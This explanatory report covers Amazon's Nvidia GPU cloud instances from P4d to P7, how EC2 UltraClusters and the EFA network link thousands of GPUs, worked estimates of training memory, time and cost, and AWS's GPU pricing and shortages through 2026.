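# Amazon's Nvidia GPU instances from P4d to P6, and EC2 UltraClusters

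## What are the P4d, P5 and P6 instances, and what changed from one to the next?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, rents out virtual servers, called instances, through its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). Customers use them over the internet and pay for the time they run. Instances whose names begin with P carry Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies use them mostly to train and run large AI models. Amazon has rented out GPUs since 2010, as Jeff Barr recalled in AWS's *New – GPU-Equipped EC2 P4 Instances*, and introduced P2 in 2016 and P3 in 2017. P4d followed in 2020, P5 in 2023, P6 in 2025 and P7 on 1 December 2026.

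A GPU does thousands of simple multiplications at once, and multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running text through the model, measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error. One GPU would take centuries to train a large model. It also has too little memory for the parameters and the working data that training keeps for each of them, all of which should be in the GPU's own memory. So engineers spread the job over many GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly.

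GPU memory is separate from the server's ordinary memory and much faster. Its size limits how much of a model each GPU can hold. NVLink is Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, and the GPUs that can reach one another over it form an NVLink domain. Traffic to GPUs outside the domain has to cross AWS's network, which is far slower. Nitro is AWS's own set of cards, which handle networking, storage and the isolation of customers from one another so that the server's main processor doesn't have to. AWS can update Nitro's firmware while the server is running, and says in *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* that it designed the system so that nobody, including its own staff, can access a customer's data.

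### Eight GPUs in a machine

Amazon put P4d on sale on 2 November 2020 (Amazon, 2020). It has eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each, 320 GB in all, and NVLink connects every GPU to the other seven. Amazon added P4de in 2022 with the 80 GB version of the same chip, which doubled the total to 640 GB.

P5 instances, introduced in 2023, use the H100. They have the same 640 GB of GPU memory as P4de, but the chip is much faster. According to AWS's *New – Amazon EC2 P5 Instances*, a P5 instance has about twice the memory bandwidth of a P4d (the rate at which the GPUs can read their own memory) and one and a half times the NVLink speed. The H100 also introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8). Most AI training on the A100 generation used 16-bit formats such as FP16. Halving the number of bits lets a chip do roughly twice as many calculations a second, but each is less precise. The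 H100 can switch between FP8 and FP16 as it runs.

In 2024 AWS introduced two instances with the H200, which has the H100's computing power and 141 GB of memory. P5e is otherwise much like P5, while P5en has newer Intel processors and up to four times the bandwidth between processor and GPU, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 instances*. AWS also sells a P5 size with one H100 instead of the usual eight.

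P6-B200, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, arrived on 15 May 2025, according to AWS News Feed (2025), an aggregator of Amazon's announcements. NVLink speed doubled to 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU, and Blackwell added a 4-bit format, FP4. P6-B300 followed on 18 November with the Blackwell Ultra chip and 50% more memory, as AWS announced in *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025).

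| Machine | On sale | GPUs in one NVLink domain | Total GPU memory | NVLink speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4d | 2 November 2020 | 8 A100 | 320 GB | 600 GB/s |
| P4de | 2022 | 8 A100 | 640 GB | 600 GB/s |
| P5 | 2023 | 8 H100 | 640 GB | 900 GB/s |
| P5e | 2024 | 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | 900 GB/s |
| P5en | 2024 | 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | 900 GB/s |
| P6-B200 | 15 May 2025 | 8 B200 | 1,440 GB | 1,800 GB/s |
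| P6e-GB200 | 9 July 2025 | 36 or 72 Blackwell | 6,660 or 13,320 GB | 1,800 GB/s |
| P6-B300 | 18 November 2025 | 8 B300 | 2,144 GB | 1,800 GB/s |
| P6e-GB300 | 2 December 2025 | 72 Blackwell Ultra | close to 20,000 GB | 1,800 GB/s |

AWS is not quite consistent about P6-B200: it gives 1,440 GB in its description and 1,432 GB in its specifications.

### From 8 GPUs to 72

The two P6e machines don't follow the eight-GPU design. AWS calls them UltraServers, its name for several instances joined into one large machine by a dedicated chip-to-chip link. The first, P6e-GB200, has either 36 or 72 GPUs connected by NVLink (AWS, *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2*, 2025).

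The P6e-GB200 UltraServer is built from modules that Nvidia calls Grace Blackwell Superchips, each with two Blackwell GPUs and one Nvidia Grace processor. Two modules make a four-GPU instance, and 18 instances make the full UltraServer. Each module delivers 10 petaflops at 8-bit precision (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and holds up to 372 GB of GPU memory. The 36 modules together provide the 360 petaflops and 13.4 TB that AWS advertises in *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs*.

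David Brown, the AWS vice president in charge of computing, said the 72 GPUs function as a single compute unit, according to insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* (2025). That is a fair description of how quickly the GPUs can communicate, but less so of the software, which still has to divide a model into 72 pieces and run across 18 separate instances.

The larger NVLink domain changes how engineers can divide a model. In tensor parallelism, a common method, they split every layer of the model across a group of GPUs. Each GPU computes its share of the layer, and the group must combine the shares before the next layer can start. This happens many times for every batch of text, so a slow link leaves the GPUs idle. On a P6e machine, each GPU has 18 times as much bandwidth over NVLink as over the AWS network, counting one direction only. Engineers therefore try to keep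 each group inside one NVLink domain, which limited it to eight GPUs before P6e.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit even more. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each fragment of text to only a few of them. When the experts are on different GPUs, the fragments have to be sent to the right GPUs and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. Spreading the experts across the domain's 72 GPUs means each GPU can hold fewer of them and have more memory for the text being processed, while the traffic stays on NVLink.

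A larger machine also has more parts that can fail. Amazon's managed training service, SageMaker HyperPod, replaces a faulty instance with a spare from the same NVLink domain, which implies that a customer who wants this protection leaves some of the domain's 72 GPUs idle.

P6e-GB300 has the same layout as P6e-GB200 but uses a different chip. It has 1.5 times the GPU memory and 1.5 times the computing power at 4-bit precision, according to AWS's announcement, *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025).

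### How many machines does a 70-billion-parameter model need?

A worked example shows what the memory column in the table means in practice. A common way of training takes up 16 bytes of GPU memory for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, in a 16-bit format
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next correction
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameter
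- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which smooth the corrections

For 70 billion parameters, that comes to 1,120 GB. Four P4d instances (32 GPUs, 1,280 GB) are enough, as are two P5 instances (16 GPUs, 1,280 GB) or one P6-B200 instance (8 GPUs).

A P5e or P5en instance, with 1,128 GB, also has enough memory in theory, but not in practice. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each pass through the network, and only 1 GB per GPU would be left for them. P6-B200 leaves about 40 GB per GPU. The memory activations need depends on the length of the text and how many passages the GPUs process at once, and engineers can reduce it by discarding some results and recomputing them later. These figures hold only if the software divides everything evenly and keeps no duplicates.

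Dividing each machine's GPU memory by 16 bytes per parameter gives the largest model it could hold in training. That is about 20 billion parameters for P4d, 40 billion for P5, 90 billion for P6-B200, 134 billion for P6-B300 and 830 billion for P6e-GB200. AWS recommends P6e-GB200 for models "at the trillion-parameter scale", but training a trillion parameters would take 16 TB, more than one P6e-GB200 has. One P6e-GB300 could hold them, with less than 4 TB to spare. Running a finished model takes far less memory because it needs neither gradients nor the optimizer's averages. At 8-bit precision, a trillion parameters take up 1 TB.

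Holding a model in memory takes much less hardware than training it in a reasonable time. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text. A P6-B200 instance can do about 18 petaflops at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of the peak. At that rate, a single instance would need about 28 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

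### What the "up to" claims compare

AWS has advertised each generation with a multiple, and the multiples are hard to compare because the baseline and the number format keep changing.

Amazon compared P4d with P3, which used Nvidia's older V100 chip. It claimed up to 3 times the speed in its press release and up to 2.5 times in Barr's post on the same launch, but tied neither figure to a named model. Customers' results are the closest thing to an outside check. GE Healthcare reported a two- to threefold gain in training medical imaging models, and Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, reported 2.4 times. Aon, a professional services firm that sells risk-modelling software to insurers, reported 2.5 times on its heaviest calculations. Zenotech, an engineering simulation company, cut its run time by 65 percent, a speedup of about 2.9 times. Amazon chose which customers to quote, so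 these are probably among the better results, but they agree with one another and none exceeds the 3 times in the press release.

AWS listed P5 at 6.4 times the computing power of P4d, but that figure compares the H100's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers on both, P5 does 8,000 trillion calculations a second and P4d does 2,496 trillion, a 3.2-fold difference. Customers who can train at 8 bits get some of the additional speedup. At launch, AWS promised training times up to 6 times shorter, but it now says "up to 4x" on its product page.

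For P6-B200, AWS changed its baseline for comparison to P5en. P6-B200 has up to 2.25 times the raw computing power of P5en, 1.6 times the memory bandwidth and 1.27 times the memory. AWS claims up to twice the performance in training and inference (running a finished model). It is plausible that performance would rise slightly less than raw computing power, since memory improved by less.

The largest gain is for P6e-GB200, which AWS says has over 20 times the computing power of P5en under NVLink. Both figures are for 8-bit numbers, but the comparison is between 72 GPUs and 8. Per GPU, computing power is about 2.5 times as high and memory about 1.3 times. The twentyfold figure matters to customers whose model has to fit within one NVLink domain, but the 2.5-times figure is more relevant for work that fits comfortably on eight GPUs.

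For P6-B300 and P6e-GB300, AWS claims 1.5 times the computing power of the B200 and GB200 machines at 4-bit precision, but no such gain at 8 or 16 bits. All of these are peak rates "without sparsity", meaning they exclude the speedup a chip gets by skipping parameters set to zero. They are therefore less inflated than many chip specifications, though they are still the sellers' own numbers.

### P7

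P6's successor, P7, went on sale on 1 December 2026 with Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia's Ian Buck wrote in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (2026) that the P7-VeraRubin UltraServer has 2.3 times the GPU compute of P6e-GB300, and that the smaller P7-Rubin instance has 2.6 times that of P6-B300. AWS gives the same multiples, along with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth for the UltraServer, according to the news site AiSeek's summary of its announcement, *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026). As in P6, the UltraServer has 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain and the instance has eight.

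The companies almost certainly compared 4-bit speeds to get the 2.3, though Buck didn't name a number format. NVIDIA rates 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 1.4 million petaflops for 4-bit training, or 35 petaflops each. A GPU in P6e-GB300 reaches about 15 petaflops at 4 bits, and 35 divided by 15 is about 2.3. The same method gives about 3.5 at 8 bits.

In a keynote reported in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), AWS chief executive Matt Garman gave figures closer to actual work: 2.5 times the inference performance of the GB300 UltraServers and nearly twice the training performance. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own test of the two 72-GPU systems, in which Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt. That test measured power efficiency in inference for AI coding agents, which have to reread a long and growing record of their own work, so the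 result has little bearing on how long a training run takes.

Memory has hardly grown. Nvidia's figures imply about 300 GB for each Rubin GPU, or about 21 TB for 72 of them, compared with nearly 20 TB in P6e-GB300. A P7 UltraServer can therefore train models of about the same size as its predecessor can, but faster.

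## How does an UltraCluster join thousands of GPUs, and how large is it?

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take one P6-B200 instance about 28 years, and a P6e-GB200 UltraServer with 72 GPUs nearly three. To finish in weeks, companies rent hundreds or thousands of machines at once, and AWS groups them in UltraClusters. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 UltraClusters*, a cluster connects thousands of instances in one Availability Zone (a data center, or several close together) over a high-speed network. The instances also share a fast file system, Amazon FSx for Lustre, which keeps the GPUs supplied with training data.

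### Why one slow connection holds up the cluster

A training cluster usually holds many copies of the model, each spread over its own group of GPUs. Each copy processes different text, so it computes different gradients. The copies have to combine their gradients, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before they update their parameters, or they would start the next step with different parameters, as Zhang, Chiu and colleagues explain in *MiCS* (2022).

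The amounts of data are large. Suppose engineers split each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model across the eight GPUs of one machine. Each GPU then has 17.5 GB of gradients in a 16-bit format, and in a common form of all-reduce it must send about twice that, or 35 GB. This takes 5.6 seconds at P4d's network speed of 50 gigabits a second (Gbps) per GPU, and 0.7 seconds at P5's 400 Gbps. Software can hide part of that time by sending the first gradients while the GPU is still calculating the rest.

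The slowest message matters as well as the average speed, because no copy can start the next step until the last gradients arrive. Shalev, Ayoub and colleagues (2020), the AWS engineers who designed the company's network protocol for this kind of work, point out in *A Cloud-Optimized Transport Protocol for Elastic and Scalable HPC* that a single late message would keep the entire cluster waiting. A long training run can have a million steps, and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each step adds almost 14 hours.

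### From one GPU's memory to another's

The Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) is AWS's network interface for traffic between instances, and it runs on the Nitro cards. A transfer between GPUs in two different machines goes roughly like this:

1. The network card reads the data straight from the GPU's memory. Nvidia's name for this is GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). Without it, the server would first have to copy the data into its ordinary memory.
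2. The card cuts the data into packets and sends them over many different paths through the network.
3. Layers of Ethernet switches forward the packets. The network is non-blocking, which means it has enough capacity for every machine to send at full speed at once.
4. The receiving card passes on the packets in whatever order they arrive, and the sending card resends any that went missing.

The operating system takes no part in the transfer itself, which saves more time.

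AWS wrote its own protocol, Scalable Reliable Datagram (SRD), to send and receive the packets. TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, normally keeps each connection on one path so that its packets stay in order. The network picks the path more or less at random, so even on a non-blocking network, two heavy connections can end up on the same link while other links are idle.

SRD spreads the packets of a single connection over many paths, measures the round-trip time on each, and avoids the slow ones. If a link fails, the card resends the lost packets on a different path without waiting for the switches to work out new routes, which takes 100 to 1,000 times longer.

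The drawback is that packets arrive out of order. Shalev and colleagues considered sorting them on the card, but the card has little memory for that, and one missing packet would delay many unrelated ones, so they left the sorting to the software above. Often there is little to sort, since each block of gradients has a known place in memory and the software only needs to detect when all of it has arrived.

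Spreading traffic over many paths doesn't help when many machines send to the same machine, and can even make the congestion worse. SRD therefore slows the senders down when round-trip times rise on most paths.

In one of the designers' tests, four servers sent 48 streams of data to a fifth. The slowest TCP transfers took 3 to 20 times as long as the ideal, while SRD stayed close to it. In another test, eight servers sent data to eight more in a different rack, over links that were only half used. TCP transfers took 50 percent longer than the ideal on average. SRD's median was 15 percent above the ideal, and even its slowest transfer was faster than TCP's average. The tests were small and compared SRD only with TCP, although most builders of AI supercomputers at the time would have considered InfiniBand instead.

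### EFA and InfiniBand

InfiniBand is a network standard for supercomputers that has its own cards and switches and, in its usual mode, delivers packets in order. Shalev and colleagues rejected a dedicated InfiniBand network as too expensive and too hard to expand. They also rejected a version that runs over Ethernet, because it needs switches to pause the senders when queues fill up. In a network as large as Amazon's, those pauses can spread congestion and occasionally cause a deadlock.

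At first, AWS customers got much less bandwidth as a result. Nvidia's own Selene supercomputer had one 200 Gbps InfiniBand card for each A100, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). That is four times P4d's bandwidth per GPU. The developers of Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, trained it on up to 4,096 A100s in P4d instances and found that the lower bandwidth had only a limited effect on overall speed. Latency, the delay before data arrives, was a bigger problem. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes EFA's latency as the main bottleneck when machines holding successive layers of the model passed results to one another, especially for smaller models.

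P5 closed the bandwidth gap with InfiniBand clusters. According to *mKernel* (2026), EFA and InfiniBand clusters now have the same nominal speed of 50 gigabytes a second per GPU, compared with 450 over NVLink inside the machine. But the nominal speed applies only to large messages. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared EFA on H200 machines with Nvidia's ConnectX-7, a card common in InfiniBand clusters, on H100 machines, both at 400 Gbps per GPU. The paper comes from Perplexity, an AI search company that runs its models on both.

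| Size of a single message | EFA | ConnectX-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 KiB | 16 Gbps | 44 Gbps |
| 256 KiB | 54 Gbps | 116 Gbps |
| 1 MiB | 145 Gbps | 245 Gbps |
| 32 MiB | 336 Gbps | 378 Gbps |

Gradient exchanges can use large messages, for which EFA is about 11 percent slower than ConnectX-7. Mixture-of-experts models send many small messages, typically around 256 KiB in Perplexity's system, and at that size EFA reaches less than half of ConnectX-7's speed. The gap was smaller when Perplexity ran DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on 64 GPUs. The EFA cluster produced 11 to 17 percent fewer tokens a second than the ConnectX-7 cluster. The EFA cluster's H200s have faster memory than the other cluster's H100s, so the slower network probably reduced output by more than that.

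Two papers from UCCL, a research project that develops communication software for GPUs, trace EFA's weakness to the card. *UCCL-EP* (2025), which describes the project's software for mixture-of-experts models, reports that EFA's firmware on P5en couldn't process small messages at a high rate. AWS confirmed that it was working on a fix. In *An Extensible Software Transport Layer for GPU Networking* (2025), the researchers moved SRD's job from the card to the server's main processor, which made all-reduce up to 1.57 times as fast and exchanges in which every GPU sends different data to every other up to 2.14 times as fast. They attribute the card's weakness to its slow Arm processor cores. The researchers were promoting their own software, but it ran over the same network, so the result suggests that the network wasn't the limit.

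AWS has improved the card since P5. It says the third version of EFA, in P5en, has up to 35 percent lower latency than the second. Like SRD, OpenAI's newer MRC protocol uses many paths and accepts packets out of order, according to UCCL.

### Network speed per GPU

AWS advertises network speed for a whole instance or UltraServer. Dividing by the number of GPUs makes the generations comparable.

| Machine | Total EFA speed | GPUs | Speed per GPU |
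|---|---|---|---|
| P4d | 400 Gbps | 8 | 50 Gbps |
| P5, P5e, P5en | 3,200 Gbps | 8 | 400 Gbps |
| P6-B200 | 3,200 Gbps | 8 | 400 Gbps |
| P6e-GB200 | 28,800 Gbps | 72 | 400 Gbps |
| P6-B300 | 6,400 Gbps | 8 | 800 Gbps |
| P7-VeraRubin | 115,200 Gbps | 72 | 1,600 Gbps |

P6e-GB200 has nine times the total network bandwidth of P5 only because it has nine times as many GPUs. For two years after P5, the bandwidth per GPU didn't change, while the GPUs became more than twice as fast. A P6-B200 GPU therefore finishes its calculations sooner than a P5 GPU, then waits just as long for the same gradients. A training run that already spent much of its time waiting on the network would have sped up less on P6-B200 than the increase in computing power suggests.

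P6-B300 has twice the network speed of P6-B200 but no more 16-bit computing power, so training at that precision gets the full benefit. P7 raises the speed further, to 1,600 Gbps per GPU, based on the UltraServer total that AiSeek reports.

### How large the clusters are

AWS's published figures are mostly maximums. In 2020, AWS announced that customers could scale P4d to over 4,000 A100s, which it said was twice as many as any other cloud provider offered. The company had built a separate network for these machines, according to AWS's *GPU-Equipped EC2 P4 Instances for Machine Learning & HPC*. In 2023 the maximum rose to 20,000 H100s and "20 exaflops", or 20 billion billion calculations a second. That is the 16-bit peak for 2,500 instances at 8,000 teraflops each, using the specifications in AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 Instances Powered by NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPUs*. For P6, AWS gives only a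 rough figure of tens of thousands of Blackwell GPUs.

There is less evidence about the size of the clusters that customers have actually used. When AWS announced P5 in March 2023, its chief executive at the time, Adam Selipsky, said many customers were already training on more than 10,000 GPUs, but he named none of them. A 2024 talk by the Amazon engineer James Hamilton, *Constraint-Driven Innovation*, provides better evidence. He described a training run on 13,760 A100s in 1,720 P4d instances, more than three times the 4,000 GPUs that AWS had advertised. Hamilton didn't say whether they were all in one UltraCluster, but GPUs that exchange gradients every few seconds need to be close together. AWS has named companies that use P5, including Anthropic and Cohere, but its announcements don't give their cluster sizes.

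"Anyone can spin up P4d instances in the EC2 UltraCluster via the console," according to AWS's *Request information on EC2 UltraClusters of P4d instances*. This gives a customer access to part of the cluster rather than all 4,000 GPUs. Access to the newer UltraServers is more restricted. AWS offered P6e-GB200 in Dallas through advance reservations, and a customer who wants P6e-GB300 has to contact a sales representative.

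AWS has even more GPUs in total. Buck wrote that it plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, but these will be spread across its infrastructure, and the figure doesn't measure how many can work on one model.

### How long a large training run takes

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and it puts extra obligations on the developer. This is about 1.6 times what a 70-billion-parameter model needs for 15 trillion tokens. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, the two clusters AWS advertised in 2020 and 2023 would reach the threshold in:

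- **4,000 A100s:** 4,000 × 312 teraflops × 0.4 is about 0.5 exaflops, so 20 million seconds, or 232 days.
- **20,000 H100s:** 20 exaflops × 0.4 is 8 exaflops, so 1.25 million seconds, or 14.5 days.

The second cluster is 16 times as fast because it has five times as many GPUs, each 3.2 times as powerful. This assumes that efficiency stays the same as the cluster grows, which is hard to achieve.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, came close on a smaller scale. They trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 512 A100s in P4d instances at 170 teraflops per GPU, or 54.5 percent of the peak. When they went from 128 GPUs to 512, each GPU kept 99.4 percent of its speed. With DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, a widely used method, the same number of GPUs reached only 62 teraflops each.

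The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the software. ZeRO-3 spreads a single copy of the model over the whole cluster, so all 512 GPUs have to exchange parameters for every layer. MiCS keeps a full copy in each group of 128 GPUs, so parameters travel only within the group, and the groups exchange gradients once every four small batches. MiCS also made up for P4d's slow network. Selene had four times the bandwidth per GPU, and each of its GPUs reached 113 to 126 teraflops, though for a model five times as large and on at least four times as many GPUs.

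The 54.5 percent figure somewhat overstates efficiency because it counts work the GPUs repeated when they recomputed activations to save memory. By the formula in the paper, this repeated work makes up about a quarter of the total. Excluding it, efficiency was about 41 percent.

The run that Hamilton described was much larger and less efficient. Amazon trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens in 48 days, including time lost to faulty machines. By the rule of six calculations per parameter per token, that took 4.8 × 10^24 calculations, about 27 percent of what 13,760 A100s could have done in that time at their peak. Hamilton didn't name the model, but *Amazon Titan TG-1*, an online profile of the language model, identifies it as Titan. Nvidia has confirmed that Amazon trained some of its largest Titan models on Nvidia GPUs with EFA.

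Amazon's engineers used tensor parallelism within each machine. They ran 43 pipelines in parallel, each made up of 40 machines that held different sets of layers. Each step covered about 4 million tokens, so training took about a million steps, at roughly one every four seconds.

The pipelines probably account for part of the lost efficiency. Each pipeline received about 93,000 tokens per step, and keeping all 40 machines busy means splitting these into at least 40 pieces of no more than 2,300 tokens each. Even then, the last machines sit idle until the first piece reaches them, and the first machines sit idle while the last piece finishes. Faults also reduced efficiency, though Hamilton gave no breakdown. At 27 percent efficiency, 20,000 H100s would need 21 days to reach the EU threshold instead of 14.5.

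## What have these GPUs cost to rent, and why have they been hard to get?

For much of the time since 2023, AWS has had fewer GPUs than its customers wanted, so the price of a machine depends on both its chips and how firmly AWS promises that it will be available.

### Ways of buying

| Way of buying | How the customer pays | What AWS guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| On-Demand | List price for the time used | Nothing, if no machine is free |
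| On-Demand Capacity Reservation | On-Demand price, even while the machine is idle | A machine for as long as the customer keeps the reservation |
| Savings Plan | Lower price for a one-year or three-year spending commitment | The price, but not a machine |
| Capacity Block | Full price in advance | A set number of machines on fixed dates |
| Private contract | Negotiated price | Whatever the contract says |

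On-Demand suits short, flexible jobs, but AWS can refuse a request when it has no machine free. An On-Demand Capacity Reservation removes that risk, but the customer pays for the machine even while it sits idle. Rojas (2026) calculates in *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000* that an idle eight-GPU machine at about $55 an hour costs nearly $4,000 over a long weekend. AWS must also have a machine free when the customer makes the reservation, so this option helps least when supply is tightest.

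With a Savings Plan, the customer commits to spending a fixed amount per hour in exchange for a lower price, but AWS does not reserve a machine for them. The cheapest plans cover one family of instances in one region, such as P5 in Northern Virginia. Others offer a smaller discount but let the customer move between families and regions, according to AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025).

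AWS compares a Capacity Block to a hotel booking in *Announcing Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML to reserve GPU capacity*. The customer chooses the dates and the number of machines, sees the price, pays it all in advance and can't cancel. AWS starts shutting the machines down 30 minutes before the booking ends, or 60 minutes for an UltraServer, to prepare them for the next customer. Savings Plan discounts don't apply, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*.

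Even a paid reservation doesn't guarantee that the machine will work the whole time. If AWS detects a fault in an UltraServer, it tells the customer but generally leaves the machine running. To get it repaired, the customer has to shut down every instance in the block and open a support case, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

A Capacity Block can contain up to 64 instances, and a customer can hold up to 256 instances across several blocks, for at most 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. With eight GPUs each, 256 instances have 2,048 GPUs, about a tenth of the number in the largest H100 cluster AWS has advertised. A company that wants a larger reservation has to negotiate with AWS, which doesn't publish its private contract prices.

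AWS limits how customers can rent some of these machines. For the first three weeks after P6-B200 went on sale in May 2025, customers could get it only through Capacity Blocks. AWS sells the P6e UltraServers by reservation or through its sales representatives.

### The shortage of 2023 and 2024

When AWS launched Capacity Blocks on 1 November 2023, it said that demand for GPUs had outpaced supply across the industry. Much of the shortage came from CoWoS packaging, a late manufacturing step in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, joins each GPU to its memory. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80 percent of its customers' demand for this packaging, and that the shortage would take about a year and a half to ease.

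Capacity Blocks let AWS pass the same GPUs from one customer to the next, though they didn't add any GPUs. A company that fears it won't get its GPUs back has a reason to keep paying for them between experiments. If it has a firm booking for the next experiment, it can release them in the meantime.

At first, Capacity Blocks offered only P5 instances in Ohio, for up to 14 days. In February 2024 AWS added P4d, whose A100 chips it had been renting out for more than three years. AWS still described its GPU instances as "highly sought-after" in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024).

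Amazon's managers expected a long shortage. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's AI infrastructure construction, told staff in 2026 that Amazon had promised its chief executive, Andy Jassy, in 2023 that AWS's capacity shortage would end before 2027. Business Insider obtained the internal material containing this remark, and 龙 summarized it in Chinese in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. Business Insider also reported in 2025 that a lack of GPUs had delayed AI projects in Amazon's retail business in 2024.

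There is much less evidence of how long AWS's customers waited. AWS gave no waiting times in its announcements, and individual complaints don't show how common long waits were. But AWS's booking rules suggest that supply improved during 2024. From November 2024, a Capacity Block could start within minutes and last up to six months, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024). AWS could offer such quick starts only if it sometimes had idle GPUs.

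### On-Demand prices

At launch, P4d cost $32.77 an hour, or $4.10 per GPU, and P5 cost $98.32, or $12.29 per GPU. P5 cost three times as much and did 3.2 times as many 16-bit calculations per second, so customers paid almost the same for each calculation.

In June 2025 AWS cut On-Demand prices by 33 percent for P4d and P4de, 44 percent for P5 and 25 percent for P5en. That brought P4d to about $22 an hour and P5 to about $55. Savings Plan prices fell by 25 to 45 percent.

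AWS said it was passing on savings from its growing scale. Along with the cuts, it opened large-scale On-Demand capacity in nine regions, eight of them outside the US, so supply had probably eased as well, at least in some places. The old On-Demand price for P5 had also become more than three times the Capacity Block price, which was $31.46 an hour for the same machine in Ohio in March 2025.

In mid-2025, Jassy said AWS still had more demand than capacity but he expected the situation to improve each quarter, Fudzilla reported.

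AWS says it won't raise On-Demand or Savings Plan prices, so when GPUs are scarce, customers on those terms are more likely to be refused an instance than charged more. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%* (2026) complained that customers could rarely start one of these machines On-Demand. That is one person's experience, but it is consistent with fixed prices during a shortage.

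### Capacity Block prices

AWS reviews Capacity Block prices every quarter. It lowered them once in 2024 and twice in 2025, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, then raised them by 15 percent over a weekend in early January 2026. P5e went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, and P5en from $36.18 to $41.61. AWS had said it would update prices that month but not whether they would rise or fall, according to Techstrong.it.

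Reports differ on which instances became more expensive. ITPro, Techstrong.it and Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent* list only P5e and P5en, while InfoQ adds P5, P4d and two Trainium instances. AWS's own prices support the shorter list, at least in leaving out P5. From July 2026 a P5 instance cost $37.76 an hour outside the US, 20 percent more than AWS charged in Ohio in March 2025. If the price had also risen 15 percent in January, it would have reached about $43, unless AWS cut it in between.

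The second rise took effect on 1 July 2026. It was about 20 percent and covered P4de, P5, P5e, P5en, P6-B200 and P6-B300, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). AWS did not change prices for P4d, P6e-GB200 or Trainium.

Prices rose by more than 20 percent for some American customers. P5en now cost $54.92 an hour in the US, 32 percent more than the usual January rate. But in Northern California, where P5e had been unusually expensive, its price fell from $49.75 to $47.76. Companies with negotiated discounts also paid more, since most of those discounts are a percentage of the list price.

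The table gives AWS's standard US rates from July. The last column shows what the example training run from earlier sections would cost at those rates, with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens at 40 percent of each machine's peak 16-bit speed.

| Machine | Per GPU per hour | Per machine per hour | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4d | $1.475 | $11.80 | $21 million |
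| P4de | $2.214 | $17.71 | $31 million |
| P5 | $5.191 | $41.53 | $23 million |
| P5e | $5.970 | $47.76 | $26 million |
| P5en | $6.865 | $54.92 | $30 million |
| P6-B200 | $12.355 | $98.84 | $24 million |
| P6-B300 | $14.040 | $112.32 | $27 million |
| P6e-GB200 | $10.582 | $761.90 | $19 million |

Newer machines finish sooner, but most don't make the work much cheaper. A GPU in P6-B200 does about seven times as many 16-bit calculations a second as one in P4d and costs about eight times as much to rent. The comparison is too favorable to P4d, whose slow network would probably keep a large cluster below 40 percent efficiency. The newer chips would also compare better in 8-bit training.

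P6e-GB200 is the cheapest, partly because AWS didn't raise its price in July. It now costs less per GPU than P6-B200, even though it has a larger NVLink domain and slightly faster GPUs. But AWS lists it only in Dallas.

Suppose a customer books the largest possible block of P6-B200 instances for two weeks. That is 64 instances with eight GPUs each, or 512 GPUs, for 336 hours:

512 × 336 × $12.355 = $2,125,455

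The customer pays all of this in advance. Before the July price rise, the same block would have cost about $1.77 million. Two weeks on 512 GPUs would complete about 9 percent of the training run in the table.

AWS scheduled its next price update for October 2026, but the outcome is unclear. Rojas, writing on 12 November, lists only the January and July rises, which suggests there was no third rise. This is weak evidence, because Rojas doesn't mention the October review.

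### Why the prices rose

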